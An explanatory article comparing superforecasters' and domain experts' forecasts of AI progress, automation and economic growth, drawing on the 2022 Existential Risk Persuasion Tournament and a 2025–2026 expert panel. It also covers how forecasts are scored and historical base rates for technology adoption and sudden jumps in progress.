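# Why superforecasters expect slower AI-driven acceleration than domain experts

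## Who the forecasters are and what they are asked about

Superforecasters are people who have shown in scored competitions that they can accurately estimate the probability of world events some months ahead. Most of them are generalists. Since 2022, several research teams have put the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI) to superforecasters and to domain experts (people recruited for their knowledge of the subject). The questions cover how fast AI will improve, how much work it will take over, and how that will affect economic growth. When the two groups disagree, superforecasters have usually expected slower change.

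Most of the comparisons come from four studies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 ("the 2022 tournament"). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated survey that the institute began in 2025 ("the expert panel"). The same year, the institute worked with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on a small study with eight experts and ten superforecasters ("the acceleration pilot"). The most recent study is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026; "the economic effects study"). Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who helped identify the first superforecasters, is a co-author of the expert panel paper and the economic effects study.

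### How a person becomes a superforecaster

In 2005 Tetlock published a long study in which 284 specialists made about 29,000 predictions about politics and economics. The specialists had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues later pointed out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the study gave the specialists little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no prize for being right.

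In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which ran until 2015. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on several hundred questions. The Good Judgment Project, a team that included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won in all four years using forecasts from volunteers.

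IARPA chose the questions from the ordinary work of intelligence analysts. Volunteers predicted whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011, and who would win the Taiwanese presidential election. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports 199 questions in the first two years. They stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 109, so volunteers usually found out the answer within months and could learn from it.

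Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which selected them after each year and put them together in elite teams of about a dozen. Entrants to the project needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. But according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, the project selected superforecasters only by their accuracy rank at the end of a season, which lasted roughly nine months and had more than 100 questions.

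With thousands of entrants, some people will finish near the top by luck. But the top 2% of one year did not fall back towards the average in the next, as they should have if they had mostly been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues report that several experts they consulted had predicted that they would. Mellers and colleagues found similar evidence among ordinary participants. They picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the two groups, about half a standard deviation, lasted for the rest of the two years.

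Part of the superforecasters' skill, though, came from working in teams with one another. Experiments with random assignment had already shown that teamwork made ordinary volunteers more accurate. Tetlock and his co-authors also left open how much being called superforecasters helped, since nobody had tested how average forecasters would perform if told they were exceptional.

The second way to become a superforecaster is through Good Judgment Open, a public website run by Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. The company adds some of the site's most accurate users to the pool. Accuracy alone is not enough, since GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists good comments and collegiality in addition to "elite accuracy". According to Murphy and colleagues, most superforecasters qualified through the ACE tournament.

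### How a forecast is scored

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form it is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 80%, and the event happens. The first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

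Many publications use a version that adds the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". On a yes/no question this doubles the figure, so the same two people would score 1.28 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. On this scale, a person who spread probability evenly over the possible answers to every question in ACE's first two years would have scored 0.53, while the average participant scored 0.30.

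The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q, the score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 20% and reports it should expect a score of 0.16. Reporting 0% instead raises the expected score to 0.20, because they get the maximum penalty the one time in five that the event occurs.

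A single score is weak evidence of skill, however, because events that a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the forecaster will look bad when they do. Only an average over many resolved questions separates skill from luck, and Atanasov and Himmelstein note that this way of finding talent does not suit questions that take many years to resolve. Many of the AI forecasts in the surveys concern 2030, 2040 or 2050. Superforecasters earned their records on other, shorter-term questions, so how well their skill carries over to AI has to be settled separately.

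### Who counts as a domain expert

Superforecasters earn the title by results. Domain experts qualify by what is on their résumés, and the résumés differ a good deal.

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 people for their expert panel: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists from non-governmental organisations. For their study of economic effects, Karger and colleagues surveyed separate groups of economists, employees of companies that build frontier models, AI policy researchers at US think tanks, superforecasters and members of the public. The economists had published on AI and the economy, spoken at major conferences on the subject or held posts in top-100 economics departments. Other studies have included specialists in forecasting AI, who study trends in computing power and the speed of research.

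Domain experts know different things. A machine-learning researcher may have a very good sense of what next year's models will do but no particular knowledge of how long hospitals or law firms take to change the way they work. A growth economist is in roughly the opposite position. Forecasting US economic growth in 2030, for example, requires both kinds of knowledge, so a gap between experts and superforecasters can mean different things depending on which experts took part.

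### Outside view and inside view

A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how often similar things have happened, while one who takes the inside view reasons from the mechanism and details of the case at hand. The past cases a forecaster treats as similar are the reference class, and the frequency of the event among them is the base rate.

On the Greek debt question, a forecaster taking the outside view would ask how often Moody's has downgraded a government with a comparably poor rating in any given two months. If it had done so in, say, 6 of 30 such periods, the base rate would be 20%. A forecaster taking the inside view would look at Greek tax receipts, the bailout talks and the agency's latest statements. Most good forecasts use both, and the order matters. The Good Judgment Project trained volunteers to look at several reference classes before turning to what was special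 about the event (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Training in probabilistic reasoning, which included this technique, made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate each year than untrained ones (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*).

Choosing the reference class is hard. The 2023 paper gives the example of whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a partial precedent, but the circumstances were different, and there are hardly any other cases. The same difficulty arises with AI. A forecaster who compares it with the spread of electricity or the computer will start from a different base rate than one who compares it with the Industrial Revolution, and neither can tell from the outside view alone which comparison is right.

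### Median and conditional forecasts

The surveys mostly report medians, which describe the centre of a group but don't show how far its highest forecasts are from the rest. If five people expect growth of 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 25%, the median is the middle answer, 3%, while the mean is 7.2%.

Participants in the expert panel often give a 25th percentile (one chance in four that the true figure will be lower), a 50th percentile and a 75th. The 50th percentile is that person's median forecast. When Murphy and colleagues report what "the median expert" predicts, they normally mean the median of these personal medians across experts. When people divide 100% among several scenarios, the researchers instead use the mean, so that the group's probabilities still add up to 100%.

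A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event has happened. ACE included such questions, including whether North Korea would set off another nuclear device if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee did not. Good Judgment Open voids a question if its condition is never met, and nobody gets a score.

Conditional questions about AI separate disagreement over how fast AI will progress from disagreement over its economic effects. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030. They asked each participant how likely each level was and what the economy would look like in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and would bring growth of 5%, with growth of 2% otherwise. Her overall expectation is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6%.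 Ben thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance but would bring growth of only 3.2%, again with 2% otherwise. His overall expectation is also 2.6%. If a survey asked only for overall growth, Anna and Ben would appear to agree, even though they disagree about both the likelihood of rapid progress and its effect on growth.

### Three things called acceleration

Acceleration is a rise in a rate of change. A quantity that doubles every year is growing fast but not accelerating, because its growth rate is constant. In the debate about AI, the word is applied to three different rates.

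Faster AI progress means that AI systems themselves improve more quickly than before. The most discussed route is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In a typical survey question, forecasters predict what score the best system will reach by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Such questions are about the level of capability, so a forecaster's view of acceleration shows only in how steeply the expected level rises.

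Faster automation means that machines take over tasks from people at a rising pace. Surveys measure this only indirectly. The expert panel includes a question on the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI, and the economic effects study includes one on the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. But workers can use AI in most of their hours without handing over a whole task, and participation also falls when a population ages.

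Faster economic growth means a rise in the yearly growth rate of output, usually gross domestic product (GDP).

The three are only loosely linked. AI could improve very fast while firms take years to reorganise around it. Firms could automate much of their clerical work without changing GDP much, if those tasks made up a small part of the economy. Karger and colleagues therefore told participants that the three scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting the systems into existing work could delay their use. A capability counted as achieved only if an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as a person.

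The forecasts also differ most on economic growth. Economists who write about "explosive growth" often mean something like 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. An economy growing that fast doubles in under three years, compared with about 28 years at 2.5%. Official and private forecasters expect American growth of about 2.0% a year over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. Economists would notice an acceleration from 2% to 3%, but it would be far from explosive.

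## How large the gap is, and where it disappears

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2100, while the median expert gave 19%. Since 2025, the two groups have mostly given similar answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. On a few questions in 2026, the superforecasters expected faster change than the experts.

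### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants had four months, ending on 31 October 2022, to forecast AI and other dangers to humanity. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The institute gave prizes for good reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so for the long-range questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer.

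According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote jointly with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts swap the two figures. The discrepancy hardly affects the AI results, because most participants answered only some of the questions. The medians for the arrival of advanced AI come from about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts, and only nine of those experts specialised in AI. The tournament's other experts studied existential risk in general or worked on different threats, such as nuclear weapons and biological risks.

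To meet the growth question's threshold, world output in some year had to exceed 115% of the highest output of any earlier year, so a rebound from a depression would count only if output passed its old peak by more than 15%. An economy that kept up such growth would double about every five years. The experts' median probability was about seven times the superforecasters'. A few AI specialists had an even higher median of 25%.

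The gap shrank in a follow-up survey that the institute ran between November 2022 and February 2023. The median answer to the growth question was 3% among 78 superforecasters and 10% among 58 experts. The 23 AI specialists among those experts had a median of only 5%. The earlier median of 25% came from five people, so one or two answers could have moved it a long way.

The follow-up answers are not very reliable either. The same survey asked for the chance of such a year by 2070, and the medians were just under 4% for superforecasters and 16% for experts. Both groups gave a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, which is inconsistent because any year that counts by 2070 also counts by 2100. The institute offered no reward for accuracy in this survey, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while it was under way. Superforecasters had the lower median on every version of the question, but the experts'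 median ranged from under two to about nine times as high, depending on which experts answered and when.

The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" to arrive in 2060, and the median expert expected it in 2046. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Both groups were very unsure, with typical 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for experts.

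Participants also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. The gap was 25 points for 2050 and about ten for 2100, which suggests that the groups disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would.

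Forecasts of spending on computing power bear more directly on acceleration because they include a growth rate. Hadshar reports in a companion post that the median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment up to the end of 2024 to use $35 million of computing, while the median expert expected $60 million. For yearly growth in that spending from 2024 to 2050, the superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11% and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%. Over those 26 years, spending would grow about fivefold at the low end of the superforecasters' range and fourfold at the low end of the experts'. At the high end, it would grow about 15-fold for the superforecasters and 100-fold for the experts. The groups had similar views of how slow growth might be, but only the experts allowed for very fast growth.

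The teams' written reasons fit this. Forecasters with lower estimates started from the cost of the largest projects at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor, while those with higher estimates assumed that rapid scaling would continue until it reached the limits of the big technology companies' budgets. One team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

Both groups' forecasts were far below the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, extrapolated spending growth of 34% to 91% a year, and even the lower rate multiplies spending about 2,000 times over 26 years. Epoch could draw on research published after the tournament closed. Still, on this question the superforecasters and the experts were much closer to each other than either group was to Epoch's extrapolation.

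The order was the same for algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing a system needs each year to do the same job. Judging by their answers to a question about image recognition, superforecasters expected efficiency to improve by 23% to 58% a year, and experts expected 41% to 70%. Epoch's range was roughly 60% to 350%.

Hadshar then fed these forecasts into an Epoch model that estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power for "transformative" AI. The median arrival date was 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers, 2052 with the experts' and 2036 with Epoch's own. The 13-year gap between the two groups is close to the 14-year gap between their direct forecasts for advanced AI. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave transformative AI a 53% chance of arriving by 2070, but superforecasters themselves gave it just under 4% in the follow-up survey.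 The survey defined transformative AI by the 15% growth threshold, which may be harder to meet than the model's definition. Even so, much of the superforecasters' caution seems to come from something other than their views on spending and algorithms.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Superforecasters did come to agree more with one another, as the standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament. Among the nine AI specialists it rose by 35%, though in a group that small a single changed answer could account for much of the rise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress on the questions that have since resolved,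 superforecasters especially.

### The expert panel in 2025

The panel has 339 experts, many more than the tournament had. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The first three waves of the survey, in 2025, covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more or less AI progress. In 69% of these forecasts, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%.

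With only 60 superforecasters, a moderate gap could easily go undetected, so the 69% with no statistically significant difference probably includes some real disagreement. Comparisons among the experts help to judge the other 30%. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Superforecasters differed significantly from the experts as a whole about four times as often, and they were the more cautious group in six out of seven of those cases. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the same people answered all the questions and the forecasts are therefore not independent. Even so, such a lopsided result is hard to attribute to luck.

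Driverless cars produced one of the larger gaps. In late 2024 they made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert expected them to make 20% by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. Both groups expected very fast growth, about 74-fold and 30-fold. Superforecasters also expected AI to use less electricity and have less effect on society than experts did. Drug discovery was the one area where superforecasters were more optimistic. They expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

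Experts disagreed with each other by more than that, so being an expert is a rather weak guide to what a panellist expects. On the same drug question, the most optimistic quarter of experts forecast at least 50%, and the most pessimistic quarter 10% or less. On whether AI would substantially help by 2040 to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%.

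The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and covered AI research and development. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute chose the questions with the research feedback loop in mind. The results it highlighted cover developments that would accompany such a loop, including programming skill, data centre construction and company size, but they do not include a forecast of how much faster research itself would go.

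Here too the groups mostly agreed, and where they did not, the experts usually expected more progress. The median expert forecast that the world's very large data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median superforecaster forecast 86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion by the end of 2032. Superforecasters gave the same chance by the end of 2033. Superforecasters expected slightly more of the new hires at the largest technology companies in 2040 to be beginners, 10% against 7.8%, which fits a view that AI will replace less of the work done by junior staff. But other forecasters attributed the weak hiring to the wider economy, so that question is only loosely about AI.

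Some superforecasters also expected much faster progress than the median expert, which a comparison of medians doesn't show. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best system to solve 33% of the hard set by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

### How the groups changed places in 2026

Superforecasters gave the earlier date this time, when forecasting the arrival of AGI in the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists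 would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

Three years is a small difference given how unsure the forecasters were. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The question is also partly about opinion, since it depends on what the panel will one day agree. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of wording before. It first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, then revised its account after critics objected that the answers were not plain probabilities. The AGI dates have a similar weakness, but it should distort the comparison between the two groups less than the dates themselves, because both groups answered the same question.

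The panel also forecast when AI systems would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, a threshold based on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and members of the public by 2037.

For the end of 2026, the two groups had nearly identical medians, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3.4 for experts, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a little more than one doubling, to take about eight months. They expected the next increase, to eight hours, to take about four years, although it is also a little more than one doubling. Superforecasters expected that increase to take about two years. This arithmetic is rough because medians from separate questions are not always consistent with each other. But both groups seem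 to have expected progress on this measure to slow sharply after 2026, the experts more so. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The same wave repeated a summer 2025 question about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Participants answered using the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each participant divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives that person's expected level.

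Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much but was still lower than the experts', with the gap narrowing from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often thought "technology of the decade" was the likeliest level. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", which experts already favoured. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

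In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, superforecasters thought a major AI-caused disaster was more likely than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event does happen, both groups gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Both also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These forecasts don't show how fast either group expects AI to advance, because unreliable systems in wide use could also cause a disaster. But they are hard to reconcile with a general belief among superforecasters that AI will not matter much.

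### The results side by side

The table gives group medians, except for the Richter Scale levels, which are means.

| When | Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |
| 2022 tournament | Arrival of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| 2022 tournament | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2022 tournament | Computing cost of the largest AI experiment by end of 2024 | $35 million | $60 million |
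| Follow-up survey, Nov 2022 to Feb 2023 | World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% |
| Panel, waves 1 to 3, 2025 | Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 8% | 20% |
| Panel, waves 1 to 3, 2025 | Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 45% | 25% |
| Panel, wave 1, 2025 | Impact by 2040, Technological Richter Scale | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| Panel, wave 4, late 2025 | Very large data centres, 2030 | 86 GW | 92 GW |
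| Panel, wave 4, late 2025 | Three tiny companies worth $10 billion each | 2033 | 2032 |
| Panel, wave 8, spring 2026 | AGI, if the panel ever agrees it exists | 2047 | 2050 |
| Panel, wave 8, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |
| Panel, wave 8, spring 2026 | Impact by 2040, Technological Richter Scale | 7.89 | 8.06 |
| Panel, wave 9, spring 2026 | Major harm event caused by AI by 2050 | 70% | 62% |

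The gap was wide in 2022 and small in the broad panel of 2025. By spring 2026 it had reversed on some questions about capability. But the same people answered the same question at different times only in the two Richter Scale rows, where the gap halved without reversing.

The AGI dates are much harder to compare with those of 2022. A system that beats strong professionals at every desk job is a more demanding target than the tournament's "advanced AI", which had to hold a conversation, answer questions, write code and learn a video game. Yet the superforecasters' median date for the harder target was 13 years earlier than their 2022 median for the easier one. Unless the panel's superforecasters are very different people from the tournament's, they must have changed their minds a good deal. The experts' median moved four years later, possibly because the target was harder or because the panel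 includes many economists and policy specialists. The 2022 expert group was also small, with only nine AI specialists. The panel had not answered the 2026 capability questions before, so it is unclear when the superforecasters overtook the experts on them, or whether they were ever behind.

### The questions closest to acceleration

The panel's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, returned to economic growth. Participants forecast growth in 2050 assuming either slow or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. For emerging and developing economies, which grew 4.4% in 2025,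 the median forecast is close to 6% even with rapid progress. Respondents argued that AI could block the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity to high-productivity jobs, and could bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

The institute's summary gives growth medians only for experts, so it does not show whether the 2022 gap on growth has closed. The experts' answers look more modest than in 2022, but the comparison is loose because the tournament's question covered the whole world and any year up to 2100, while this one covers groups of countries in a single year.

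In the same wave, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller, so they appear to think the speed of AI progress matters less for these diseases than experts do. Many participants doubted that new treatments would be decisive in the near term, because weak health systems and poverty keep the number of deaths high. The two groups gave the same forecast for how much Americans would value AI itself, expecting that by 2030, with rapid progress, the average chatbot user would want about $1,500 to give up AI for a month.

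The acceleration pilot and the economic effects study address acceleration more directly than the panel does. METR (2025) ran the pilot because researchers disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply for the speed of later progress. The table lists the participants and subject of each of the four studies.

| Study | Experts | Superforecasters | What it covers on acceleration |
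|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 80 or 89, from AI, existential risk and other threats | 89 or 80 | Extreme growth, arrival of advanced AI, spending on computing |
| Expert panel, from 2025 | 339, from policy, computer science, industry and economics | 60 | Capability, adoption, and growth under slow or rapid AI progress |
| Acceleration pilot, 2025 | 8 | 10 | Whether AI that does research would speed up AI progress |
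| Economic effects study, 2026 | Economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, as separate groups | A separate group | Growth and employment under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress |

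## The case from history for expecting slower change

Most of economic history supported the superforecasters who doubted in 2022 that the world economy would ever grow by more than 15% in a year. Many inventions have changed daily life since the late nineteenth century, but none pushed growth in the richest countries far from its usual rate for long. The important ones also took decades to raise productivity.

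### Growth of about 2% a year

Output per person in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870, a period in which electric light, cars, antibiotics, jet aircraft, computers and the internet all arrived. Growth sometimes ran above or below 2% for a decade or two and then returned to about that rate. In the Great Depression output fell by more than a quarter in four years, yet by the early 1940s the economy was roughly where it would have been if the growth of the 1920s had continued.

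The economy grew by 2% a year as people adopted electricity, then cars, then computers, and each invention kept growth going as the gains from earlier ones ran out. The growth rate didn't rise even though the number of scientists and engineers increased many times over in the same period. A forecaster who takes this view can believe that AI will matter as much as electricity did and still expect 2% growth, because growth might fall below that without AI.

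This record describes only the country at the technological frontier, the United States, which grows mainly by inventing things. Countries that copy existing technology have grown much faster, and China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978. An economy can evidently build factories, move workers and raise output at several times the American rate if the ideas already exist. World growth of 15% would still be much faster than China's growth. Some small countries have passed 15% in single years, usually because of oil, as Guyana did in 2022, but the world as a whole cannot grow by exporting.

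### Why the benefits come late

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David compared electricity with computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He noted that around 1900 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. An owner who replaced the engine with one electric motor saved some fuel and little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use a lighter, single-storey building. Firms built such factories only as the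 old ones wore out. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's power station opened.

Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% in the mid-1990s, then fell back about a decade later. Economists call inventions like these general-purpose technologies, because firms in almost every industry find uses for them and have to reorganise to benefit.

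Karger and colleagues write that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change the whole economy, citing a 2010 study by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The economists in the economic effects study mentioned adoption lags among their reasons for forecasting growth close to its historical trend.

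AI may spread faster than electricity did. It reaches users through phones and computers they already own, and Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Capable AI systems might also do some of the reorganising themselves. But even if the software is cheap, a hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients still has to settle who is liable for mistakes, change how its staff work and satisfy regulators.

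Delays like these are a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a much weaker reason to doubt explosive growth by 2100. If a technology as useful as electricity arrived in 2040 and its benefits took forty years to appear, they would still appear by 2080. To justify a 2.75% chance of explosive growth by 2100, a forecaster who expects slow adoption also has to believe that sufficiently capable AI is far off, or that its benefits will be modest once they arrive, as electricity's were for the economy as a whole.

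### How often technologies jump ahead

Growth could also speed up because a technology improves very suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected historical cases of this to judge whether AI might improve as suddenly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the results for 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives.

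The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record length for bridges had been growing by ten metres a year and a new bridge beat the record by a thousand metres, that would be a jump of 100 years. They found ten events that clearly moved some trend ahead by more than 100 years. Another 53 events produced smaller jumps, or jumps that were uncertain because the trend was too irregular.

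Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example of a sudden jump in technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Other examples include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, a German gun in the First World War that fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, and a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a far higher temperature than any earlier material.

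On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in a given year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. Such jumps occurred at some point in 32% of the trends, but that is too high for technology in general, because many of the trends were suggested to the researchers for their apparent jumps. A looser survey in *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its writer guessed that about a third of those would pass the stricter test, or 4 in 50, and thought that even this might be too high.

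The two AI-related trends in the study were smooth. Progress in computer chess was so regular that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off much of the interest in neural networks in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier progress on the same test. Two trends are too few to support a strong conclusion, and Grace is careful not to rely on them.

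Jumps were also more common in narrow measures than in broad ones. Grace counted 4.6 jumps of any size per trend for features of particular products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for all other trends. World economic output is about the broadest measure there is, so a sudden improvement in one technology affects only part of it, and jumps in different technologies come at different times. Grace intuitively expects narrow trends to average out into something smoother, but is not sure that they do.

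For the question of acceleration, though, a one-off jump matters less than a lasting change in speed. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. The brightest artificial light, for example, had been getting brighter by about half a percent a year, then improved by an average of 90% a year for 65 years as engineers developed lasers. In 14 of the 15 trends, at least one change of speed coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, large jumps are rare but tend to come at the start of a period of faster progress, so a forecaster who saw one in AI would have reason to expect faster progress to follow.

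The study also explains how slow progress can produce a sudden result. From 1903, aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. AI could have a similar threshold. A system that does 90% of a job may save an employer some money, while one that does all of it may replace the worker, so the economic effect could change abruptly even if the system's abilities improve smoothly.

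### Turning the record into a probability

An event that has never happened has no base rate, but forecasters still have to give it some probability. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to do this, which statisticians call the rule of succession. After n years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

The rule assumes that the event has the same probability p every year and that, before any evidence, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of n years in a row without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m such years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years will also pass without it, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

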